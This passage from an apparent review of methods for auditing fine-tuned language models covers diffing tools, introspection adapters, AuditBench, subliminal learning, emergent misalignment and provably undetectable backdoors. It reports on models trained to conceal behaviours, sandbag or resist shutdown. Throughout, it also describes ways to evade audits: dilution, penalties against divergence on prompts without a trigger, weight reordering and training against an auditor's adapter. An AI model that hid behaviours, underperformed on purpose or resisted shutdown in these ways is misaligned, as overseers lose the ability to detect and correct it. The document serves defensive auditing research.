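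Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test on cake models trained with varying amounts of web text, from none to twice as much as the cake documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens did, and an agent given its tokens earned better grades. This is good evidence that dilution obscures the effects of fine-tuning less in the model's predictions than in its average activation. But the comparison covers only one subject and one small model, and it used the weaker of the lens's two translators, which applies the model's output layer directly to δ̄. The stronger translator, Patchscope, might have narrowed the gap.

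Dilution also produced a false lead, as tokens related to pornography often moved up the lists when the share of web text rose. Kocher and colleagues suggest that web text contains a lot of such language, and that training on it may undo some of the suppression from the model's earlier chat training. A verifier who saw those tokens could easily accuse a supplier wrongly.

A single list also mixes together everything the fine-tuning taught. To separate several subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the logit differences into a table M, with one row per position and one column per token. They keep only the K largest rises in each row and set the rest to zero. They then look for two much smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to M:

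M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group is present at each position. They tried this with five groups on a model that had learned the cake facts and some false facts about comments in computer code. One group contained "Cake", "culinary" and the Chinese word for baking. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", but also "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents, and the last two captured word endings and a pattern of capitalisation. So the method separated the two subjects, though three of the five groups reflected form rather than subject. Both subjects were also a major part of the training, so the developer's undeclared 5% would be a harder case.

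### A model with 52 planted biases

The most demanding test of Diff Mining used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing game. Researchers had trained it to hold and act on 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, it was trained to believe that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there, and to numbers with a decimal place, as in "15.0 push-ups". The researchers then trained the model to hide all this. In the original game, some teams failed to work out what was wrong with their model even after tens of hours of work.

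One pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "AI" was among the tokens raised most at about 60% of positions, which fits the biases' shared theme. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth, with "atomic", "aluminum" and "decimal" ranked slightly lower.

An auditor who saw the token "Kotlin" could decide to examine how the model writes Kotlin, but could not tell from the token that the model avoids one particular feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues also already had the list of biases when they matched the tokens to it. The biases cover more than a dozen programming languages as well as chemistry, law, poetry and mathematics, so a word as general as "math" or "Tech" was likely to match something. The matches for "Kotlin" and "atomic" are much less likely to be due to chance. Running the same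 matching on a Llama model without the biases would show how many chance matches to expect.

The choice of text also affected which biases showed up. One bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and words for colours rose to the top only when the researchers used multilingual text. Another was about writing probabilities as odds, and "odds" appeared when they used school mathematics problems. An auditor who suspects a subject can therefore look for it with suitable text. If she has no subject in mind and uses only web pages, she may miss most of the planted behaviours, as happened here.

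### What a blank result means

Suppose again that one in ten adapters conceals something. The agent with the Activation Difference Lens missed the broad subject in 9% of the 33 test models. If that rate applied to concealed subjects and there were no false alarms, 9 of the 100 bad adapters in a batch of 1,000 would pass, as would the 900 clean ones, so finding nothing would reduce the risk from 10% to about 1%. But if the supplier had mixed in enough ordinary text for the lens to miss everything, finding nothing would leave the risk at 10%. The developer can't tell which case she is in because the supplier hasn't shown her how much ordinary text it mixed in.

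Her own case is worse than either. If 5% of the training set is undeclared, the ratio of undeclared to unrelated data is 1:19, and the published tests stop at 1:2. The medical examples would also leave a trace, and medical words could fill the whole list. A blank result from either method is therefore very weak evidence that her adapter learned nothing else.

Besides dilution, a supplier can hide a behaviour by training the model to match the base model on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour. On ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method they tried. They then retrained the models with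 a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. The word naming the behaviour fell far down the lists from both Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens, because both methods look for traces on ordinary text and the penalty removes them.

A method that uses the weight difference worked much better. It takes the directions that the fine-tuning writes most strongly into each layer, estimates how the later layers would transform them, and translates the result into tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, half of which used the penalty, it ranked a word for the backdoor in its top ten. Two changes hid the backdoor from this method but not from the other two methods. One was reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes subtracting the weights meaningless. The other was training only the layers that read from the model's main stream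 of activations.

No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so a careful verifier would run at least one that withstands each. A small adapter gives the verifier some protection, because a rank-16 update cannot reorder thousands of units. The supplier could still choose which layers to train and presumably combine that with the penalty.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also checked for false positives. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their apparent detections, a set of refusal words and the trigger itself, also appeared in the controls. A model learns to recognise a trigger from seeing it in training, even if the trigger has no effect on its behaviour. An auditor also could not use their score directly, since it requires knowing the right word in advance.

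### Ordinary post-training

Minder and colleagues present their result partly as a warning. Researchers use narrowly trained test models like the cake model to stand in for models that picked up a behaviour during ordinary training. Minder and colleagues argue that this may be unrealistic because narrow training leaves an artificially strong trace. A method that finds the cake facts may therefore succeed because of how the test model was made.

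Their other experiments support the warning. When they compared three base models with their released chat versions, they found no clear trace of the chat training. They also found almost no trace in three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food and satellite images, which are closer to what a supplier might sell. With only the tokens and steered text, the agent still described the training better than a chat-only agent that could ask 50 questions. When it could also ask five questions, it lost that advantage, because it tended to notice the right clue and then get sidetracked. The agent could not send images to the models, so a better-equipped one might find more.

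Diff Mining has one encouraging result on a model that nobody built as a test. Kocher and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version that DeepSeek had trained on step-by-step reasoning from its R1 model. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". These tokens correctly identify a broad fine-tune as training on reasoning, but they show the style of the training text and little about its subjects.

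In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success depended heavily on how the test model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all their tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from synthetic documents, as the cake model did. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and then had a different kind of training to hide the behaviour. On that group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

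It is also unclear how much a verifier gains from looking inside the model when the fine-tuning is broad. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model asked to describe how two models' behaviour differed did about as well as a method that compares internal features. They also note that there are no established criteria for judging such descriptions.

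The developer could get more relevant error rates by making her own test models. She could train some adapters on public medical questions with 5% of another subject mixed in, train others without it, and measure each method's miss rate and false positive rate. These adapters would be much like the supplier's, but the rates would cover only the subjects she thought to include.

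## Training a model to report what fine-tuning changed

Because the makers of test models like these know what each one learned, they can also use the models to train an adapter that makes other fine-tunes of the same base model describe what they learned. The verifier asks a question in plain English and gets a sentence back, which is easier to interpret than a list of tokens. She has to add the adapter to the fine-tune's weights, so a customer of a hosted model can't use this method.

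### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues made the basketball model described earlier to test this idea, which they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. It has four steps:

1. Pick a question, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and write thousands of possible answers.
2. For each answer, have a language model write examples that fit it, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on them.
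3. Train one new adapter across all of these fine-tunes, leaving everything else frozen, until each fine-tune gives its own answer to the question.
4. Add the adapter to a fine-tune whose training data is unknown, and ask the same question.

Step 3 minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | q, yᵢ,<ₜ ; Mᵢ ⊕ A)

Here Mᵢ is one of the n fine-tunes, and Mᵢ ⊕ A is that fine-tune with the adapter A added. The question is q, yᵢ,ₜ is token t of the right answer for Mᵢ, and yᵢ,<ₜ is the tokens before it. This is the usual training loss, computed only on the answers. The adapter and the question are the same in every term, so A has to make the answer depend on the fine-tune.

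The basketball model was one of 4,760, each with its own hidden topic and three-digit trigger code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. On two models with 4 billion parameters, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 and 4.82 on the five-point scale. Guesses based on twenty ordinary questions averaged 1.38 and 1.55, and guesses based on twenty questions that included the trigger averaged 4.73 and 4.62. Asking one question with the adapter therefore worked about as well as asking twenty questions that included the trigger.

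The method needs many training models. The average score was 2.32 with 36 of them and 4.17 with 291. But small models are cheap to make. Each fine-tune of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model cost about 1.6 cents in computing time, or about $77 for all 4,760, not counting the cost of writing the training examples.

The adapter was trained only on rank-1 fine-tunes, but it did about as well at every rank up to 64. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. On fine-tunes that changed every parameter, it scored 4.58 on Gemma but only 2.75 on Qwen.

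In a second test, each fine-tune learned from 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline without stating it, and a new adapter had to make the model produce the headline. The answers averaged 4.22 and 4.56. Asking the fine-tune for a news story and summarising the result scored 3.65 and 4.11, so the adapter added less here. Some of its errors were also plausible. For a headline about a coalition that got armed officers removed from schools, one answer described a coalition getting rid of school uniforms.

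Neither adapter worked on the other's models. On a scale where the lowest possible score is 1, the topic adapter averaged 1.25 and 1.08 on the news models, and the news adapter averaged 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the trigger code instead of the topic, and these got none of the 100 codes right on any of five models. A verifier might therefore learn what a hidden behaviour is without learning what triggers it. The developer is worse off because she does not know what kind of thing her supplier's adapter might hide, so she does not know which reporting adapter to train.

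### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to overcome the failure to transfer by using a much larger base model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and training on far more varied behaviours. Their 682 fine-tunes fall into eight categories. Some models bring up tidal pools in every conversation, some add errors when asked to fix spelling, some always choose the cheapest house, and some play harmful or harmless roles. Others sandbag, meaning they fail at a subject on purpose, unless the prompt contains a password. In one category, which resembles the developer's problem of the undeclared 5%, the models learned an odd habit, such as inserting made-up times of day, from only 6–15% of their training examples.

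They also added a second stage of training to discourage invented reports. They held back a tenth of the behaviours, had the adapter report on those models, and asked a language model to score each report for accuracy. They then paired better reports with worse ones and trained the adapter with direct preference optimisation, whose loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log (p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

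The better report is y⁺ and the worse one is y⁻. The probability the model now gives to a report is p, and the probability it gave before this stage is p₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the better report gains probability relative to the worse one.

Shenoy and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the larger model. In tests on three sizes of Qwen model, the share of answers that correctly described a held-out behaviour rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

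Adding categories helped mainly with behaviours like the ones in training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of categories from one to seven raised the share of correct answers from 20.5% to 64.4% on held-out models from the training categories. On AuditBench, whose models are very different from those in training, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

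### AuditBench

The 56 models in AuditBench are a hard test because Sheshadri and colleagues trained them to conceal what they had learned. They taught each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the behaviour appeared.

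An automated questioner then looked for prompts that led a model to confess, and another language model rewrote those answers to remove the confessions. Half of the AuditBench models were trained to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half were also trained to avoid the original confessions, which made them harder to audit. With two ways of teaching a behaviour and two ways of concealing it, there are four versions of each behaviour.

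With an introspection adapter, the standard AuditBench agent identified the behaviour in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or alters activations. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the tool that writes varied openings for the model to continue, and 53.2% for the runner-up. The adapter's lead over the opening-writing tool is only one point, which could easily be chance with 896 runs per tool. Writing openings does not require the weights, so a verifier who can only send raw prompts might do about as well as one using the adapter.

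Direct questioning gives a more favourable figure, with 50 of the 56 models describing their behaviour correctly at least once when the adapter was on. But a verifier who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell it from the wrong ones.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the model with 52 planted biases. In answer to 100 general questions, the model named 16 of the biases with the adapter on and two with it off. Diff Mining had found tokens for about as many biases as the adapter, but a sentence that states a bias is far more useful than the single word "Kotlin". The model never stated the goal behind the biases, which was to score well with reward models, so an auditor would have had to work that out from the list.

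A shortlist of five behaviours drawn from the adapter's reports included the true behaviour in 57.8% of runs on fine-tuning attacks disguised to look harmless.

### False reports

These figures all come from models with something to report. Shenoy and colleagues point out that counting correct descriptions measures only true positives. When they added the adapter to models without the behaviours it had learned to report, the models often reported those behaviours anyway. This was especially a problem with the original Llama model, where many of the reports were made up.

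The training procedure probably explains much of this. Every model used in training had a behaviour to report, and the right answer always described it. The preference stage taught the adapter to favour one description over another, but it included no pairs in which "nothing unusual" was the right answer for an ordinary model.

Suppose the medical adapter from the developer's supplier modifies the same Llama model. She adds an introspection adapter and questions the model, and one of its answers is that it downplays fire risks. She should ask the original Llama the same questions with only the introspection adapter on. If it gives that answer about as often, the medical adapter is probably not the cause.

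A model could also report a behaviour that it already had before fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues trained introspection adapters on base models that already had a hidden behaviour, without training the adapters to report it. The models described it in 8–10% of answers, compared with 22–26% when fine-tuning had added the behaviour afterwards.

The best evidence on false reports comes from two sandbagging models that the UK AI Security Institute had used in an auditing game. Ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the introspection adapter on, 33.0% of their answers reported some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models, which do not sandbag.

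The adapter never properly described the real behaviour. Its answers mostly copied the format of its training set, for example by claiming to get questions about current events wrong unless the prompt contains a password. Shenoy and colleagues therefore counted any claim of underperformance as a success.

If one model in ten sandbags, a single such claim raises the probability that the model making it sandbags from 10% to only 19%. Asking more questions would help if every honest model made such claims at a rate of exactly 15.8% and every sandbagger at 33.0%. A test that flagged any model making 25 or more such claims in 100 questions would then wrongly flag about 1% of honest models and miss about 3% of sandbaggers.

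But 15.8% is an average, and some honest models will have much higher rates than others. Measuring that variation requires testing many honest models, because asking one model more questions only gives a more precise rate for that model. The researchers had no harmless fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama to use as controls. They also warn that the adapter may be responding to some feature unrelated to sandbagging that the two sandbaggers share with the sandbagging models in the training set, such as the way their makers trained them.

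Reducing false reports may also increase misses. In one comparison, adding the models with harmless roles to the training set cut the average rate of correct reports for the more harmful AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to report harm.

Another approach is to look for internal evidence that a report is genuine. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests on the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-one change to a single layer did 69% as well as a full adapter. They conclude that the fine-tuned model already contains the information and the adapter only brings it out. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that this needn't be introspection, because fine-tuning could have stored a description of the model's preferences, and an accurate report might merely retrieve it. A stored description is a weaker basis for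 an audit, because a supplier could presumably train the model to store a false one.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preferences. In the models that reported these preferences accurately, the computations behind the choices and the reports were more alike than in the models that didn't. A verifier can compare these computations without knowing the hidden preferences, which would make the method useful in an audit, but so far it covers only this restricted setting.

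### Side effects in public fine-tunes

Until August 2026, this work relied on behaviours that researchers had planted. The developer's supplier may have planted nothing, but ordinary medical training could still have made the model more willing to help with dangerous requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters to report changes of this kind. They downloaded 213 public adapters for two base models and gave 1,523 harmful requests, in 13 categories such as fraud and cyberattacks, to each base model and fine-tune. A language model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The change in category c is the difference between the average scores:

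Δe_c = e_c(fine-tune) − e_c(base)

The introspection adapter then had to make each fine-tuned model report whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. "Largely unchanged" could be the correct answer, so false alarms counted against the adapter.

They also designed a new kind of adapter, DAIA. A standard introspection adapter takes the same input as the layer it modifies, and the layer adds the adapter's output to the fine-tune's. DAIA instead takes the base model's output and the fine-tune's change to it as separate inputs, so it can respond to the change directly. This requires the fine-tuning to be in a separate adapter, so if the supplier had merged it into the base model's weights, the developer would first have to recover the difference between the merged and base weights.

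The table gives the share of correct answers on fine-tunes that were not in the training set.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common training answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Classifier on activations | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
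| DAIA | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter beats the constant answer in only one of the four columns. DAIA beats it in all four, but by less than a point on Gemma with new categories. In that column, DAIA does worse than the standard adapter on a measure that weights safer, riskier and unchanged equally, which suggests that DAIA usually gave the most common answer.

Side effects are therefore much harder to report than planted behaviours. A developer worried about these 13 categories would do better to run the 1,523 requests herself. Yoshida and colleagues see self-reports as an easy first check before such tests. Their adapters also gave longer descriptions of what had changed, which a classifier can't do. These descriptions were consistently better than those the fine-tuned models produced without an adapter.

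### Merging models to get more training data

These adapters are also limited by having too few fine-tuned models to train on. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained an introspection adapter on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' smaller fine-tunes, which it quickly memorised. By step 300 it had trained on each one about 18 times, and its training loss was close to zero. After that, its reports on AuditBench got slightly worse.

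Their remedy is to make new training models by averaging pairs of existing ones:

θ̃ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ

Here θᵢ and θⱼ are the weights of two fine-tunes, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If both fine-tunes come from the same base model, the merged model usually still works well and behaves like a blend of the two. For AuditBench, a language model combined the two fine-tunes' descriptions into one, which was used as the correct answer for the merged model. Merging requires no extra fine-tuning.

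When three quarters of the training models were merged models, the share of AuditBench answers that named the right behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to about 20%. It rose by only 0.36 points for models that had learned from documents and then been trained against their original confessions. The adapter had barely helped with those models before, either. Boëlle and colleagues think these models are too unlike the training models for merging to help, since averaging two known behaviours can't produce an unknown one.

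The gains were steadier on ordinary language tasks, such as translation and question answering. The adapter was also more robust on these tasks when the fine-tunes had a different rank or learning rate from those in its training set. This matters because a verifier seldom knows how a supplier chose these settings. But every task in that test also appeared in the adapter's training set, so the results show only that the adapter can recognise a known task in a new fine-tune.

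### What a certificate would need

Boëlle and colleagues suggest that an adapter like theirs could certify models fine-tuned by other people, and that its owner might keep it private. Secrecy would matter because a supplier with access to the adapter could test a model against it and keep training until the reports looked harmless. Suppliers could already do this with the adapters that Shenoy and colleagues have released.

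A certificate would first need the unmodified base model and many fine-tunes of it known to be clean as controls. One useful control comes from a related method in *LoRAcles*, which describes language models that read an adapter's weights directly and answer questions about them without running the fine-tune. These models set a new record on AuditBench and were the first to have some success at describing triggers, though they too report behaviours the fine-tune doesn't have.

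The documentation for one such model, *LoRAcle*, gives its loss on the correct descriptions of 181 unfamiliar fine-tunes. The loss was 1.80 when the model read the right weights, 2.49 when it read random numbers and 2.68 when it read another fine-tune's weights. Its reports therefore depend on the weights, but this test doesn't show that they are true. The documentation warns that the model can attach the wrong name to a fact.

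The verifier would also have to choose the questions, the number of answers, the judge and the alarm threshold before testing. AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of ten guesses is right, which is reasonable for comparing tools. But if one suspicious guess out of ten were enough for an alarm, a supplier with nothing to hide would fail.

Once those choices are fixed, the verifier can measure the error rates. If 300 clean fine-tunes produce no alarms, she can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the miss rate is below 5%, she needs to test 59 fine-tunes with hidden behaviours and get an alarm on every one. Catching both of the UK institute's sandbaggers would only show, at the same confidence, that the miss rate is below 78%. At Goel and colleagues' prices, training 359 small models would cost about six dollars, so cost is not a good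 reason to omit the controls for models of that size.

The miss rate would apply only to fine-tunes like the developer's 59 test models. *LoRAcles* reports that its models currently pick up only the most salient changes, which in her case means the medical training. The test models should therefore be trained mostly on medical data, with a small share of something else. Even then, Boëlle and colleagues expect adapters trained on ordinary fine-tunes to do poorly on models trained by reinforcement learning, and the supplier may not have said which method it used.

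## When the training data would not reveal what was learned

Suppose the supplier relents and lets the developer read its whole training set, and she finds only medical questions with sensible answers. She still can't be sure what the model learned, because training can have effects that nobody would expect from reading the examples.

### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences by training on lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. For a preference for wolves, it goes as follows:

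1. Tell one copy of the model, the teacher, in its system prompt that it loves wolves, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. Fine-tune a second copy, the student, on those answers without the teacher's prompt.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

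The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 50.4% afterwards, using an adapter of rank 32.

Training on numbers does not have this effect by itself. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. For this student and for students whose teachers had the trait, they compared the average change in activations with the change that a trait prompt causes in the teacher. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed at about 0.1 for the control but rose steadily for the other students.

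The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters instead of an adapter. It also depended on the system prompt. A student model trained with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who did not know the supplier's prompt could easily miss such a preference.

Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got preferences of almost 100% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and searched for good training settings, which may explain the difference. A reader could not have predicted either result from the numbers alone.

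### Why the student needs the same starting model

Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the signal that passes a preference from teacher to student depends largely on accidental connections in the model's weights. A careful reader could perhaps spot a meaningful link, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats have nine lives. To test whether the signal depends on such links, the researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful link, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

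A model with different weights lacks those connections, so subliminal learning usually fails between different models. It can still work when the teacher answers a broad range of questions instead of continuing numbers.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same parameters. Suppose training changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of how much each output changes when each parameter changes, so the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The inner product of the two changes is

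Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. It moves towards the teacher unless their outputs on those inputs are identical. If Δ was a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for wolves, the student's step also slightly increases its own preference for wolves.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this result is local, so it does not guarantee that later steps will go the same way. The result also doesn't strictly cover the wolf experiment, where a prompt changed the teacher's behaviour but not its parameters.

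Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps in a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten outputs, and had three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The student's training steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small component in that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

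The training text need not come from the teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own answers to harmless prompts. A misaligned teacher, trained to give harmful answers, only scored each token. The students became misaligned, and more strongly than when they trained on the teacher's text. The training text from such a run would contain only the student's own writing.

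### Using the base model to read the data

Someone who has both the dataset and the base model can find more than a human reader can. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the system prompt that would make the base model most likely to produce the data. They first optimise numbers that stand in for the prompt, then ask the model to put them into words, keeping the sentences that best predict the dataset. On number lists generated by teacher models that each favoured one of four animals, the method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did.

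The method also named the animal for some datasets that had not changed the student's preference. It therefore detects what the teacher put into the data, and a verifier would still have to test the student to find out whether it learned the preference. When both checkpoints are available, comparing their activations can provide some evidence of this, as with the cat-loving model described earlier.

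### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In emergent misalignment, the flaw in the training data is easy to see, but its effects extend far beyond the task being trained. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had selected for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how widespread the behaviour was.

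The original experiment had two controls. One used secure code for the same requests. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Training on the same code can therefore have different effects depending on why the user wants it.

The choice of model and the length of training also affect whether a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on 5,400 of the code examples. Only two became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. Two suppliers could therefore train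 on identical data, and one could end up with a misaligned model while the other's behaves normally.

Adding harmless data can hide misalignment from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% with a system prompt to format answers as Python strings. Some misalignment remained under this prompt even with 5% insecure code, the share the developer is worried about. The control with legitimate requests also looked less safe in this study, where GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar educational explanation.

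Reading the data would help here, because a developer who found code in a supposedly medical dataset could then test the model with prompts that resemble code. Ordinary safety questions would probably reveal nothing.

### Predicting side effects from the data

Surprising effects also occur outside experiments. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset Anthropic used to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills. Anthropic found after release that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

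Ye and colleagues built an automated search for more such datasets and found 6,575, each a set of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that cause a behaviour such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers predicted the behaviour correctly in 63% of trials on 64 of the datasets, and a leading language model did so in 86%. Guessing would be right half the time. The search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so these figures don't measure how common such datasets are. The developer should still not rely on her own reading of the data, and a language model is likely to predict the effects better than she can.

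Language models did much worse on a broader test. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had them predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a named problem, such as flattery or deception. The leading models had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built system reached 0.80 by combining an AI agent's reading of the dataset with how often each problem had appeared in earlier fine-tunes and how prone the model already was to it.

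That system was right 69.7% of the time on a test set in which half the cases developed the problem. In the full test set, only about 22% did. If the system were equally accurate on cases that developed the problem and cases that didn't, about 39% of its warnings there would be correct. It could help a supplier decide which datasets to examine first, but a warning would not be enough to reject a dataset.

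What fine-tuning teaches a model is hard to predict partly because it depends on the model as well as the data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the examples that cause the most misalignment differ from one model to another. Predictions would therefore have to account for the base model, as Chen and colleagues' system does to a small extent.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

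A supplier could also give the developer an honest dataset and plant a backdoor by other means. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They define a backdoor as something that lets whoever holds a secret key change the classifier's output by slightly altering any input. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

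The first result applies to every way of training a classifier and to verifiers who can only query the model. Without the key, no efficient test can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Like most of modern cryptography, this result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The second result is that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one meaningfully better than guessing, even if the verifier has the weights and the training data. It covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that some mathematical problems are hard to solve. For networks that use cosine functions, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For networks that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the problem is finding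 a small, densely connected group hidden in a random network of linked points.

In this second case, the supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The backdoor stays hidden even if the supplier later reveals those numbers. A signed training record would therefore have to prove that the supplier generated the random numbers honestly, unless the client supplied them.

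*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to deeper networks, using a different kind of backdoor, which makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Even unlimited computing power gives a verifier only a small advantage in detecting it. But the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

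Language models do not fit these conditions, and neither result with full access covers a LoRA adapter trained in the usual way. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier extension to language models as far from practical, partly because even models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. The query-only result is more general. A language model choosing its next token is a kind of classifier, so customers of a hosted model should assume that some backdoors could be undetectable by any test they can run.

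*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers backdoors planted by an attacker who can influence training only through the answers attached to the examples. If training can teach the model a rule for recognising triggers, a verifier can learn the same rule by running the same procedure on as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. A verifier who has the poisoned dataset already has those examples if she can tell which answers are malicious. Without the dataset, she first has to find some triggers, and Kaneko's result does not help her find them or detect that a backdoor exists.

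A verifier may not always need to detect a backdoor to defend against it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that some backdoors can be removed without being found. However, this depends on the correct answers having a particular structure, which answers to medical questions don't obviously have.

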